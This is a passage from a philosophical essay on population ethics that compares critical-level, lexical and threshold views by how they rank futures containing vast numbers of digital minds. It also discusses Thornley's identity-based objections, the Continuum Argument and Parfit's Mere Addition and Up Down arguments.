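The choice of 5 is arbitrary, and a lower critical level might give a different order. For any critical level c, the scores in trillions are:

- Few: 1 − 0.01c
- Many: 20 − 10c
- Mixed: 19.48 − 10c

Few and Many score the same when the critical level c satisfies 9.99c = 19, or c ≈ 1.90. Many is better than Few at lower critical levels and worse at higher ones. Few overtakes Mixed at about 1.85, so between 1.85 and 1.90 the order is Many, Few, Mixed.

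The break-even level between Few and Many depends on the size of Many. If Many has n minds at level 2, the break-even level is

2 − 980 billion ÷ (n − 10 billion).

This gives 0 for 500 billion minds, 1.01 for 1 trillion, 1.90 for 10 trillion and 1.99 for 100 trillion. As n grows, the result approaches 2 but never reaches it. At a critical level of 1.95, Few ranks above Many with its 10 trillion minds, but would rank below it if Many had just under 20 trillion. Few ranks higher at every size only if the critical level is 2 or more.

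A critical level therefore reverses the ranking only if it is almost as high as the digital minds' welfare level, or higher. Setting it at 1 would halve what each mind in Many contributes, but Many would still rank above Few, by 10 trillion to 0.99 trillion. At 2, each of those minds would add nothing, and above 2, each would make the future worse. A critical-level view therefore cannot imply both that these lives make a future better and that no number of them could outweigh Few. Parfit needed a lexical view to hold both claims.

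Critical levels also affect the choice between creating more minds and creating better ones, because they lower the value of adding a life but not the value of improving one. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, gives an example in which humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving this century. If it survives, 10¹⁶ people will live at an average level of 10. One donation would raise the chance of survival to 90.1 per cent, and another would raise the average level to 10.01. On the total view, the donation for survival has the greater expected value, by 9.01 × 10¹⁶ to 9.009 × 10¹⁶. With a critical level of 4, the donation for welfare wins by 5.409 × 10¹⁶ to 5.406 × 10¹⁶. (Thornley describes the risk of extinction as falling from 10 to 9.99 per cent, but the calculation needs it to fall to 9.9 per cent.)

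### Ranges, and lives that count for nothing

With a critical range from 0 to 5, Few and Many are incomparable because Many leads by 20 trillion to 1 trillion when c is 0, while Few leads when c is 5. Few and Mixed are incomparable for the same reason. But Many scores 0.52 trillion more than Mixed for every value of c, so it is better.

Few and Mixed stay incomparable even if Mixed becomes much worse, which is the greediness that Broome noticed. Suppose more of Mixed's 10 trillion minds had lives at −50 instead of 2. When c is 0, Mixed would still score higher than Few until about 365 billion minds had terrible lives, more than 36 times the population of Few, so the view would not rank Few above Mixed before then.

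If lives between 0 and 5 count for nothing, the ranking from best to worst is Few, Many, Mixed. Few scores between 0.95 trillion and 1 trillion, depending on whether one subtracts the critical level from excellent lives too. Many scores 0, and Mixed scores at most −0.5 trillion. Adding more minds at level 2 doesn't change any of these scores. Few ranks first only because the view treats 10 trillion lives, each good for the mind living it, as no better than an empty future.

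### The positive threshold

If the positive threshold is between 2 and 100, and 10 billion excellent lives are enough to outweigh any number of modest ones, then Few is better than Many regardless of Many's size, although each added mind still improves Many. Mixed comes last because it has as many minds as Many, and 10 billion of them are worse off.

Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, proves that if 10 billion excellent lives are better than any number of lives at level 2, then Few could not be worse than Many even if it had only one excellent life. Like Mogensen's argument about terrible lives, the proof repeats a single step. If one excellent life were worse than the 10 trillion lives in Many, replacing an excellent life with 10 trillion lives at level 2 would be an improvement. Doing this for all 10 billion excellent lives would produce a better outcome with 10²³ lives at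 level 2, which contradicts the assumption.

If every two populations are comparable, the single excellent life must be better than Many. Nebel finds that too extreme and suggests that the two are incomparable. In that case, if only the goodness of outcomes matters and it is wrong to choose an outcome that is worse than an available alternative, it would be permissible to choose either the single life or Many, but wrong to choose Many over Few. In a footnote, however, Nebel reports having come to doubt that incomparability is possible. If it isn't possible, a supporter of the positive threshold who keeps separability and transitivity must accept that one excellent mind is better than 10 trillion modest ones.

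A fixed threshold also gives odd results when two futures are very similar. In the earlier example of the lexical view, Few has 30 billion units of the best things in life, and a lead of at least 3 billion units outweighs any amount of ordinary goods. Suppose Few loses 2 billion of those units while one of its minds gains a moment of mild pleasure. Because the loss is below 3 billion units, the new version of Few would not be worse than the old one. Yet losing a fifteenth of the best things in life for one pleasant moment surely makes a future worse. Nebel raises this objection to single-threshold views and treats them as only a starting point for a view with several thresholds.

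Anyone who puts the threshold just below the best human lives also needs a better reason than that humans live above it. Sebo observes that, to much larger minds, a large population of beings like us would resemble the crowded world of the Repugnant Conclusion. If some digital minds could reach welfare level 10,000, they might put the threshold at 5,000, and 10 billion such lives would then be better than any number of lives at level 100.

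### The negative threshold

Suppose the negative threshold is −40 and 10 billion terrible lives are enough to trigger it. Mixed then ranks last, because no number of minds at level 2 can make up for its 10 billion minds at −50. If the threshold were −60, lives at −50 would not be bad enough to trigger it, and Mixed would rank second, as it does on the total view.

The negative threshold doesn't rank Few against Many, since neither contains a terrible life. If total welfare decides between them, the order from best to worst is Many, Few, Mixed. If a positive threshold decides, the order is Few, Many, Mixed. Lexical Total Utilitarianism also ranks them Few, Many, Mixed, because on its scale for deep and important things, Few totals 30 billion, Many totals 0 and Mixed totals −30 billion.

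Other kinds of floor limit the number or the share of terrible lives. A limit of one million terrible lives excludes Mixed, but a limit of one in a hundred does not, because only one in a thousand of its minds has such a life.

### The orders side by side

The table uses the −40 floor and includes suffering only in Mixed. It also compares Many and Mixed with an empty future, because views that rank the two in the same order can differ on whether either is better than an empty one.

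| View | Order of the three futures | Many against an empty future | Mixed against an empty future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Many, Mixed, Few | Better | Better |
| Critical level of 1.95 | Few, Many, Mixed | Better | Worse |
| Critical level of 5 | Few, Many, Mixed | Worse | Worse |
| Critical range from 0 to 5 | Many above Mixed; Few incomparable with both | Incomparable | Incomparable |
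| Lives from 0 to 5 count for nothing | Few, Many, Mixed | Equally good | Worse |
| Positive threshold | Few, Many, Mixed | Better | Left open |
| Total view with a negative threshold | Many, Few, Mixed | Better | Worse |
| Positive and negative thresholds | Few, Many, Mixed | Better | Worse |
| Only suffering counts | Few and Many equal, Mixed last | Equally good | Worse |

Five of the nine views rank Few first, Many second and Mixed third. But those five would disagree if the only choice were between Many and no minds at all. The positive threshold would favour creating Many, while a critical level of 5 would favour creating nobody. Someone who prefers Few to Many may not want to call Many bad, and the positive threshold suits that person better.

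If the minds in Few were human, the total view would rank humanity's flourishing below a vast number of barely good digital lives. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that, given recent developments in animal science and computer engineering, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization" if certain ethical principles are correct. They also note that someone might find this absurd enough to reject the principles instead. Rejecting the total view would not necessarily change the ranking, because Many still ranks first under a critical level of 1 or when a negative threshold is added to the total view.

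### When the minds have different goods

The two readings of the positive threshold can rank Many and Few differently, depending on which goods the minds in Many have. Only the quantitative reading would put Few first if those minds had the best things in life but suffered enough to stay at level 2, as in Roller-Coaster Z. If they were instead at level 100 but had only uniform pleasure, Few would rank first only on the qualitative reading.

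A critical level of 5 matches the quantitative reading in both cases. Many scores −30 trillion in the version like Roller-Coaster Z and 950 trillion in the version with uniform pleasure, because the formula uses only welfare levels.

Supporters of the qualitative reading also need to explain why tiny amounts of the best things in life shouldn't add up across 10 trillion minds. Nebel suggests that it might matter only whether a mind is autonomous enough, or its life meaningful enough, so slight traces wouldn't count. A mind that can only check invoices would then fall short of that standard, however pleasant its work.

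Nebel also considers requiring a combination of goods. The philosopher James Griffin's list of goods includes satisfying personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, an appreciation of great beauty and the chance to accomplish something. A mind that only hears one great piece of music has at most one of these, so it would not meet this requirement. On either approach, the restrictions developers put on digital minds could affect the ranking as much as how those minds feel.

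### Raising the digital minds above level 2

On most of the views, the ranking changes if the 10 trillion minds in Many have better lives. On the total view, Many is better than Few once its minds have welfare above 0.1. With a critical level of 5, Many is better above about 5.1. With a critical range from 0 to 5, the two are incomparable between 0.1 and 5.1, and Many is better above that. If lives from 0 to 5 add no value, Many becomes better just above 5. All these views therefore rank Many first if its minds are at level 6, even though each mind in Many is still far worse off than a mind in Few.

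A positive threshold can keep Few ranked above Many up to a much higher welfare level in Many. With a sharp threshold at 50, Few would be better than any number of minds at 49.9. At 50.1, the 10 trillion minds would pass the threshold, and their total welfare would be about 500 times that of Few. The hierarchy in Parfit's manuscript avoids such a jump, because the verdict shifts gradually from Few to Many as the minds in Many improve.

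In his 2016 paper, Parfit is less favourable to the larger population. He compares people at level 100 with a million times as many people at level 99, and claims that the larger population would be at most imprecisely equal to the smaller one. By the same reasoning, Many would not be better than Few even if its minds were at 99. That is hard to believe, because Many would have 990 times as much total welfare and each of its minds would be only slightly worse off. Parfit conceded that his claim was not plausible in itself, but accepted it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

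The two versions of the negative threshold can rank Mixed differently if its good lives improve. Suppose the 9.99 trillion minds at level 2 rise to level 100, while the other 10 billion stay at −50. On the modest version, excellent lives can make up for terrible ones, so Mixed could now be the best of the three futures, but on the strong version it still comes last.

People's reactions to these levels also depend on how good a life at level 0 is. Some defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion suggest that affluent Westerners have lives barely worth living. If so, the minds in Many may live about as well as affluent Westerners, and preferring Many to Few seems less repugnant. Nebel replies that setting level 0 this high makes the total view's treatment of bad lives harder to accept. A life at −1 might then be only slightly worse than an affluent Westerner's, yet on the total view 500 billion such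 lives would be as bad as the 10 billion terrible lives in Mixed.

### How many lives does a digital mind live?

The rankings so far count each digital mind as one life. The total view doesn't depend on that assumption, since one life at 100, ten lives at 10 and a hundred lives at 1 all have a total welfare of 100. With a critical level of 5, however, they score 95, 50 and −400, because the formula subtracts 5 for every life.

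It is usually clear where a human life begins and ends, but digital minds may be harder to count. Suppose that a mind runs in fifty separate sessions, each worth 2 to it, and remembers the earlier sessions. If welfare adds up across the sessions, this is either one life at level 100 or fifty lives at level 2. The same 20 trillion units of welfare in Many can produce very different scores:

| How the welfare in Many divides into lives | Score with a critical level of 5 |
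|---|---|
| 10 trillion lives at 2 | −30 trillion |
| 3.33 trillion lives at 6 | 3.33 trillion |
| 200 billion lives at 100 | 19 trillion |
| 10 billion lives at 2,000 | 19.95 trillion |

Many therefore ranks ahead of Few if we count every three of its minds as one life. The quantitative positive threshold has a similar problem, because fifty sessions may pass it when counted together, even though each falls far short alone.

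Floors for lifetime welfare also depend on how lives are counted. If each terrible life in Mixed counted as fifty lives at −1, nobody would be below a floor of −40, although there would be just as much suffering. A developer could then meet the floor by restarting a suffering mind often enough for each run to count as a new life. A limit on the intensity of suffering would not have this loophole.

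### Thornley's argument from the identity of lives

Thornley argues that critical-level and critical-range views are problematic because their rankings depend on which stretches of experience belong to the same life, a relation Thornley calls biographical identity.

One of the arguments uses an imaginary machine called the LifeTransformer, which stores the information needed to create a new person, Leah. When Emile walks in, the machine replaces some of his cells with cells that match hers. At setting 0, nothing changes. At setting 1,000, the machine replaces his whole brain and body, and the person who walks out is exactly like Leah. At settings in between, the person who walks out shares some psychological features with Emile and some with Leah.

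Suppose Emile's life before he enters the machine is worth 5, and the life of whoever walks out is worth 4 from then on. With a critical level of 4, the two stretches score (5 + 4) − 4 = 5 if they form one life and (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if they are two lives. If Emile had stayed out of the machine, a life at level 8 would have scored 4, and a life at level 6 would have scored 2.

If there is always a definite answer about whether two stretches belong to the same life, then at some point replacing a few more cells must turn one life into two. That would take the outcome from better than Emile's life at level 8 to worse than his life at level 6. With a critical range from 0 to 4, the change is smaller, from better than the life at level 8 to incomparable even with the life at level 6.

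A defender could accept the sudden drop, because the difference between one life and two matters a great deal on these views. Thornley finds this implausible when a few cells and faint memories can determine whether there is one life or two. Lowering the critical level shrinks the drop, but only setting it to 0 removes the drop entirely, and that gives the total view.

Another reply is that a single life can be worth less than the sum of its parts. This removes the drop only if joining two stretches of life reduces their combined welfare by exactly 4. But every further moment of a life is also a stretch of life, so adding it would reduce the total by 4 too. It would then be better for someone to die than to live through another moment worth less than 4 on its own.

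A more promising reply is to subtract the critical level gradually. At setting 1, the formula might subtract an extra 0.004 for the person who walks out; at setting 2, an extra 0.008; and so on. This avoids the drop, but Thornley objects that it would make research in Egyptology relevant after all.

Suppose a scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun, whose new stretch of life would be worth 9, or a new person at welfare level 10. With a critical level of 4, the new person would add 6. The duplicate would add 9 minus some discount, so creating the duplicate is better if the discount is less than 3. The scientist may therefore have to find out how closely the duplicate's memories and desires, including minor tastes, match the pharaoh's.

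One could reply that the resemblance is relevant because bringing somebody back to life is better than creating somebody new. Thornley answers that the resemblance would matter on these views even if both stretches of life contained only mild, uniform pleasure. Critical-level views were supposed to have an advantage over averaging because they didn't require this kind of research into past lives. Restoring a digital mind from an old backup would raise the same question, since the mind may have changed a great deal after the backup.

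### Paused minds

Thornley thinks the best way to avoid Egyptology is to hold that a life, like a fire, cannot go out and later resume as the same one. The duplicate of Tutankhamun is then a new person, however close the resemblance. But if a wonderful life repeatedly blinked out of existence and back, each blink would end one life and start another. With enough blinks, a critical-level view would rank a population of such lives below any population of awful lives. A critical-range view whose range includes positive welfare levels would not rank the blinking lives above the awful ones.

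Such interruptions could be routine for digital minds. Suppose that someone pauses each of the 10 billion minds in Few 620 times, and that every pause ends a life. Each mind then lives 621 lives, with a combined welfare of 100. With a critical level of 5, each mind scores 100 − (5 × 621) = −3,005, and Few scores −30.05 trillion, slightly less than Many. Nightly shutdowns would reverse the ranking in less than two years, even if the minds never noticed them.

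A defender can deny that every pause ends a life. On Jeff McMahan's account of personal identity, which Thornley adapts to lives, a person continues to exist only if enough of the same brain keeps existing and working to support the capacity for consciousness. A paused program that stays in a computer's memory might keep this capacity, as a person in dreamless sleep does. Deleting a mind and loading a saved copy on another machine seems more like Parfit's Teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and creates a replica from new matter. The ranking of Few would then depend on how its operators store and move the minds, which seems irrelevant if the minds experience the same things either way.

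### Copied and merged minds

Shulman and Bostrom point out that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. Thornley considers a similar case in which surgeons divide Asiya's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Both resulting people share her psychological features and continue her stream of consciousness.

When a person divides in two, the formula might subtract the critical level for both resulting people, for one of them, half of it for each, or for neither. Suppose the critical level is 4, and each branch lives a stretch worth 1 before dividing again. Each division then adds 2 units of welfare, but every option except the last subtracts at least 4. With any of those options, enough divisions would make the population worse than any population of awful lives, even though each branch could be much like part of a long and wonderful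 life. Thornley concludes that the only tenable option is to subtract nothing when a life divides.

But exempting branches brings the Repugnant Conclusion back. Suppose a developer starts with 10 billion minds and immediately copies them until there are 10 trillion, each of which then has welfare of 2. Many scores 19.95 trillion if the formula subtracts 5 only once for each original mind and its copies, but −30 trillion if it subtracts 5 for every mind. The same minds with the same experiences therefore rank far above or far below Few, depending on whether they count as branches or new lives.

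A defender could say that copying a running program differs from dividing a brain because the original can continue on the same hardware, so only the copy begins a new life. But if each then has welfare worth 4, the original adds 4 to the future's score and the copy adds −1. It is hard to see why one would make the future better and the other worse when they might have identical memories and live equally well. The reply also fails if someone stops the original and starts two copies from the saved file.

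One could instead treat all the branches as parts of a single life and add up their welfare. Many would then consist of 10 billion lives at level 2,000 and would outrank Few even on the quantitative positive threshold. Thornley rejects this combination of claims because it implies that you could meet someone living your own life who could tell you what has recently happened in it. It also implies that splitting into enough drab branches would be better for you than any wonderful life.

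Merging raises the same problem in reverse, though Thornley doesn't discuss it. Suppose two digital minds each live a stretch worth 4, then merge into one mind that lives another stretch worth 4. The total is 12. With a critical level of 5, the score is 7 if this is all one life, 2 if only one of the original lives continues after the merger, and −3 if the merger ends both and begins a third.

Counting everything as one life would make last-minute mergers very valuable. Two minds at level 4 would together score −2 if they never merged, but 3 if they merged just before they ceased to exist. Merging the minds in Many this way could raise that future from far below an empty one to well above Few without improving anyone's experience.

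### Can a critical-level view avoid counting lives?

A defender could subtract an amount for each year of experience instead of for each life. Pausing, copying or merging minds would then make no difference in itself. But if the amount were 0.1 a year, a year worth 0.05 to a mind would make the future worse, so ending its life before that year would make the future better. Blackorby and colleagues could say that a positive critical level gives no reason to end modest lives early, but a defender of this version could not.

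Adopting a convention for counting digital minds wouldn't solve the problem either. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, so that nobody could win an election by making copies. Legislators can settle such matters by choosing a rule, but Thornley argues that if there is no fact about whether two stretches of experience belong to one life, we can't make one future better than another by stipulating an answer. Thornley has some sympathy for this as a separate argument against critical-level views but doesn't rely on it.

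Thornley takes the problems with identity as support for the total view. These problems equally support a lexical view that adds up each kind of welfare separately, as Nebel's does. Such a view can put Few ahead of Many without counting lives, as long as the most important goods don't depend on where one life ends and another begins. A lifelong friendship or project might depend on that, in which case pausing or copying a mind could still change the ranking.

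## Can a series of small steps defeat a threshold?

Comparing Few with Many leaves out the lives in between, which are a problem for lexical views. Suppose lives at level 100 are lexically better than lives at level 2. A developer could build minds at 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 2, each only slightly worse off than the one before. Critics of lexical thresholds ask where in this series such a great difference in value could begin, and no point seems plausible.

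### The Continuum Argument

Parfit called this objection the Continuum Argument and presented it as an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Written out in full, it has three premises:

- For any population whose members all have the same positive welfare level, some much larger population at a slightly lower level would be better.
- A finite number of slight reductions leads from an excellent life to a life barely worth living.
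- "Better than" is transitive.

By the first premise, some larger population at level 99 is better than Few, some still larger population at level 98 is better than that one, and so on. After 98 steps, the series reaches a population at level 2 that is better than Few. On the total view, multiplying the number of minds by ten at each step would be more than enough to make each population better than the last, and the series would end with 10¹⁰⁸ minds.

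Arrhenius calls the first premise Quantity and the second Finite Fine-grainedness. The steps can differ in kind. One might shorten a life by a minute, and the next might add a minor pain. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, defends the second premise with a hedonist example. A blissful life has a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute, and a drab life has one minute of the same pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. Removing one millisecond of pleasure at a time turns the first life into the second in about three trillion steps.

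Parfit thought the same reasoning would lead to conclusions we should reject. Gradual changes connect human beings with the earliest sentient animals, so the reasoning would imply that enough lizards basking in the sun would be better than many of the best human lives. We can also imagine people who stop developing at 12, at 11, and so on down to birth. It would then follow that enough permanent babies would be better than many flourishing adults.

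### Does the series ever reach level 2?

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that Parfit's main premise doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion, because the steps might get smaller and smaller. Suppose welfare falls by 1 in the first step, and each later fall is 97.5 per cent of the one before:

100, 99, 98.025, 97.074, …

All the falls add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.975) = 40, so the levels approach 60 but never reach it. After a hundred steps, the level is still about 63.2. Each population could be better than the one before it, however long the series continued, and none would be near level 2. The Continuum Fallacy is the assumption that an endless falling series must eventually pass any lower level.

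Broome gives no formula for ranking populations, but a simple one shows how this could happen. Let the value of n minds at level w be

V = w × n ÷ (n + 10 billion).

Few then scores 100 × ½ = 50. A larger population at a lower level can score more, but the number of minds it needs rises steeply:

| Welfare level | Minds needed to be better than Few |
|---|---|
| 75 | More than 20 billion |
| 60 | More than 50 billion |
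| 51 | More than 500 billion |
| 50.1 | More than 5 trillion |
| 50 | No number is enough |

In Broome's terms, level 50 is an asymptote. As numbers grow, the level needed to beat Few gets closer to 50 but never reaches it. This ranking is precise and makes any two populations comparable. It also gives no special importance to a life at level 50. If we started from 10 billion minds at level 3, the score to beat would be 1.5, and just over 30 billion minds at level 2 would beat it.

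The formula places a ceiling on the value of adding lives at any given level, and Parfit rejected such ceilings. Broome replies that an asymptote is only a fact about how populations rank, and that we could choose a scale on which each extra person adds the same value. The amount of welfare that an extra life can make up for still diminishes, but Broome argues that this must happen on any view that sometimes lets greater numbers compensate for lower welfare.

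Broome assumes that welfare can vary continuously, as the length of a pain seems to. This is less obvious for digital minds, since a program runs in separate steps and a computer's memory has only finitely many states. If welfare came in indivisible units, the falls in welfare could not shrink forever, and the main premise would imply the Repugnant Conclusion after all. But Broome points out that the premise might then be false, and that with very small units it might fail only for populations too large to exist.

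A more serious limitation is that critics can strengthen the premise. The weaker premise is that for every population, there is some loss of welfare that greater numbers could outweigh. The size of that loss can vary between populations, so the steps can shrink. Critics can instead claim that there is some fixed loss, such as one level, that greater numbers could outweigh for every population, which prevents the steps from shrinking.

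Parfit's official premise is the weaker one, but he explained it by saying that a large enough gain in numbers could outweigh any slight loss in quality, which is the stronger premise. So Broome has found a gap in the argument as Parfit stated it, and Parfit's own explanation fills it.

Broome accepts that the stronger premise leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but he thinks the premise isn't compelling once people notice that an asymptote is possible. The stronger and weaker premises differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", and people may not intuitively notice the difference. Many people don't accept even the weaker premise. When economists assess a road-safety project, they count the lives it saves but not the children the survivors will later have. Broome takes this to show that they don't regard adding people as a benefit.

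### A superior life next to an inferior one

Under the formula, the stronger premise fails between 51 and 50. A trillion minds at 51 are better than Few, but no number of minds at 50 is better than that trillion. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved in 2005 that a failure like this must occur somewhere in such a series. Nebel's *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015) discusses their result and its importance for lexical views.

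One kind of life is superior to another, in the sense used here, if enough lives of the first kind are better than any number of the second. If the ranking is transitive and every two populations are comparable, then in any finite series whose first kind of life is superior to its last, at least one kind is superior to the next.

To see why, suppose that no kind of life in the series from 100 to 2 is superior to the next. However many minds there are at 100, some number at 99 would then be at least as good. Some number at 98 would be at least as good as those, and so on. By transitivity, some number at 2 would be at least as good as the minds at 100, however many there were. Lives at 100 would therefore not be superior to lives at 2, which contradicts the assumption that they are.

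Suppose the threshold falls between two digital minds that run almost the same program. They have the same friends, projects and memories, but the one above the threshold enjoys a conversation for a few seconds longer. Enough minds just above the threshold would be better than any number just below it, even though neither mind would notice the difference. A few seconds of conversation seems far too small a difference to outweigh trillions of additional lives, and this is even harder to accept if the steps are smaller.

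James Griffin suggested that the series of steps might stop where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish anything beyond staying alive. If so, not every step is small, because losing such a capacity is more than a slight loss. But a critic can divide that loss into smaller steps, since a mind could become slightly less able to appreciate beauty without losing the capacity.

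Nebel answers that we might care much more about whether a capacity exists at all than about how strong it is, and that the point where it disappears may be vague. Ordinary morality already gives great weight to vague distinctions. For example, whether a sexual act is permissible can depend on whether someone's consent was informed and free, though both come in degrees. This example gives less support to lexical superiority, which requires the difference to outweigh any number of lives.

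The result is also weaker if some populations are not fully comparable. It then implies only that, at some step, no number of the next lives would be better than a large enough number of the lives before them, though they may not be worse either. Nebel still counts this against lexical views, but thinks it is much easier to accept.

### Imprecisely equal neighbours

Parfit's answer uses this weaker relation. He asks whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, so composers and scientists can be compared, but it is hard to believe that Bach and Einstein could be exactly equal. Parfit thought they were probably imprecisely equal. In that case, a slightly more accomplished Bach might still be no greater than Einstein.

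Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet the less successful writing career is clearly worse than the more successful one. So when comparisons are imprecise, neither "not worse than" nor imprecise equality is transitive.

Parfit therefore rejects the first premise of the Continuum Argument. He holds that a larger population at a slightly lower level is at most imprecisely equal to the smaller one. Few might then be imprecisely equal to a larger population at level 99, and that population to a still larger one at level 98. Imprecise equality is not transitive, so Few can still be better than every population at level 2.

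Suppose, for example, that we compare only populations of at least 10 billion, and that a larger population at a lower welfare level is worse if the gap is more than 30 levels and imprecisely equal otherwise. In a series of increasingly large populations with lives at 100, 80 and 60, each population is then imprecisely equal to the next, so no kind of life in the series is superior to its neighbour. But a population at 100 is still better than any population at 60.

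An exact limit of 30 levels would still produce a sharp line. Few would be imprecisely equal to a larger population at 70 but better than any population at 69.9. Parfit avoids this by surrounding the zones of imprecise equality with zones of indeterminacy, where there is no definite answer about whether two populations are imprecisely equal or one is better.

The unpublished hierarchy in "Towards Theory X", which Beard and Kaczmarek describe, has similar zones. But under its first tier, if two goods differ very little, a large enough quantity of the lesser one is better. If this were true of every step from 100 to 2, the Continuum Argument would succeed, however the other tiers treated larger differences. The 2016 paper avoids the problem by denying that greater numbers could make up for even a slight loss in the quality of everyone's lives. One could instead keep the first tier and let the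 differences it covers shrink, as they do in Broome's series.

Parfit thought his denial may seem hard to believe partly because the argument presents one step at a time. People make a similar mistake about pollution when they ignore the combined effect of many acts that each do very little harm. The comparison is imperfect, because each step in the Continuum Argument also adds a vast number of good lives. Someone who accepts the total view can count every small loss and still think the gains are greater.

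Thomas finds a different weakness in the appeal to imprecise equality. If neighbouring populations are imprecisely equal, neither is better, so it is unclear why people are tempted to say that the larger one is better rather than worse. Broome doubts that imprecision is what blocks the argument. If a population is only imprecisely equal to its neighbour, one would expect enough additional minds to make it better, but Parfit has to say that no number of them would. According to Broome, only an asymptote could explain that, and an asymptote would block the argument without any imprecision.

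Thomas also argues that the Imprecise Lexical View is false. He uses a gamble with a small chance of producing Few to argue that the difference in value between Few and Many must be less than a million times the difference between Many and a future with ten times as many minds. If added lives keep their full value, a future with enough minds at level 2 would exceed Many by more than Few does, and would therefore be better than Few.

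Parfit could reject the judgement about the gamble or deny that these differences can be compared. Suppose the best things and ordinary goods in each life are measured separately, and no amount of ordinary goods equals a large difference in the best things. Then the ordinary goods in additional minds' lives can't outweigh such a difference, however many minds there are, even though each keeps its full value. Thomas's argument therefore depends on the judgement about the gamble as well as on the claim that added lives keep their full value.

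### A threshold with no exact location

Thomas thinks vagueness is a better explanation than imprecise equality. In a line of a thousand people, each a millimetre shorter than the last, the first person might be two metres tall and the last about one metre. It seems that if one person is tall, the next must be too, but it doesn't follow that the last person is tall. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, and most respond that "tall" is vague.

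The Continuum Argument can take the same form. Call a welfare level sufficient if enough lives at that level would be better than Few. Level 99 seems sufficient, and if one level is sufficient, the next one down seems to be too. It would follow that level 2 is sufficient. Someone who already finds that conclusion unbelievable can reply that "sufficient" is vague, as "tall" is.

Thomas gives a simple model in which lives above a certain level count as very good and lives below a matching negative level count as very bad. The model ranks populations by their number of very good lives minus their number of very bad ones, using total welfare to break ties. Suppose it is vague which level from 41 to 60 a life must reach to be very good, so that there are twenty ways to draw the line. Each step down the series crosses the line on at most one of them, so greater numbers could make up for that step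 on at least nineteen. Yet Few is better than any number of lives at level 2 on all twenty. This explains why each step looks acceptable even though not all of them can be.

On theories of vagueness that keep classical logic, one step still crosses the threshold, although no step is definitely the one that does. People already have to accept something similar about tallness, but accepting it here seems harder because much more depends on where the threshold is. In Thomas's model, even one very good life is better than any number of modest ones, and he concedes that models like this don't look very promising in themselves.

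A sorites argument also doesn't prove that a term is vague. Broome imagines a row of coins, each heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect. The term "heavier than average" is precise, even though it seems plausible that if one coin is heavier than average, so is the next. The line between sufficient and insufficient levels could be just as sharp.

### Raising, adding and redistributing

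Some arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion don't assume that greater numbers can make up for lower welfare. The best known is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. In Nebel's version, A contains 10 billion people at level 100. A+ contains the same people at 100 and so many others at level 1 that the average is below 2. Z has as many people as A+, all at level 2. Three claims about these worlds seem plausible:

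- A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds lives worth living.
- Z is better than A+, because it has more welfare and distributes it equally.
- Z is not better than A.

They can't all be true. Parfit's early response was that A+ might be neither worse than A nor at least as good, as when two things are imprecisely equal. His later Up Down Argument, which closely resembles Huemer's argument from three principles, rules out this response by making the original people much better off. If A has 10 billion people, the numbers are:

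| World | People and welfare levels | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion |
| Alpha | 10 billion at 200, and 10 quadrillion at 1 | About 10,000 trillion |
| Y | Everyone in Alpha's population at 2 | About 20,000 trillion |

Parfit accepts the step to Alpha, because the gain to the best-off people outweighs the badness of the inequality, but rejects the step to Y because the best things in life would be lost. Rejecting Y means forgoing gains about 5,000 times as large as the losses, since a change from Alpha to Y would take 198 levels from each of 10 billion people and give one level to each of 10 quadrillion others.

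Parfit allows for the view that one ought to choose Y over Alpha for the sake of these gains, even though Y would be the worse world. But on this view, if all three worlds are available, one ought to choose A, although Alpha is better than A. If one would otherwise choose Alpha over A, adding Y as an option switches the choice to A, even though one should not choose Y either.

Supporters of a lexical view that adds up welfare have a simpler reply. Suppose the best-off people in Alpha each have 6 units of the best things in life, and nobody in Y has any. Alpha has 60 billion units and Y has none, so on this view Y does not have the greater sum of welfare. Supporters can therefore accept that a greater and more equal sum is always better, which Parfit has to deny. As Thomas points out, that principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion only if a single number can represent each person's welfare.

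### The smaller version of the argument

Parfit's hardest case uses much smaller differences. Raised A Plus contains 10 billion people at level 101 and 10 quadrillion at 95. World B has the same number of people, all at 99. The argument is that Raised A Plus is better than A, and B is better than Raised A Plus, so B is better than A. Repeating the argument at lower and lower levels leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

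Parfit thinks nobody could defensibly deny that Raised A Plus is better than A. He therefore rejects the claim that B is better than Raised A Plus, and calls the two imprecisely equal. B has more welfare and no inequality, but the best things in people's lives would be slightly worse there. In the move from Raised A Plus to B, the best-off people lose only two levels while a million times as many people gain four. This makes his view hard to believe, but he finds the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

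This comparison is not enough to justify the claim. Arrhenius, crediting Jimmy Goodrich, notes that there may be a less implausible way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit earlier suggested that worlds are less precisely comparable when they contain different numbers of people. That would not help here, because B and Raised A Plus contain the same number of people. After Arrhenius criticised the suggestion, Parfit changed his paper to say that imprecision comes from conflicts between values. Beard and Kaczmarek mention anecdotal evidence that Parfit still believed the earlier idea.

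Arrhenius doubts that there is a conflict of values between Raised A Plus and B. In B, the best things in life might be slightly worse for the best-off people but better for everyone else, which could be why the others rise from 95 to 99. Or both worlds might contain the same best things, with pain shared more equally in B. In either case, it is hard to see what B has lost that could balance its advantages.

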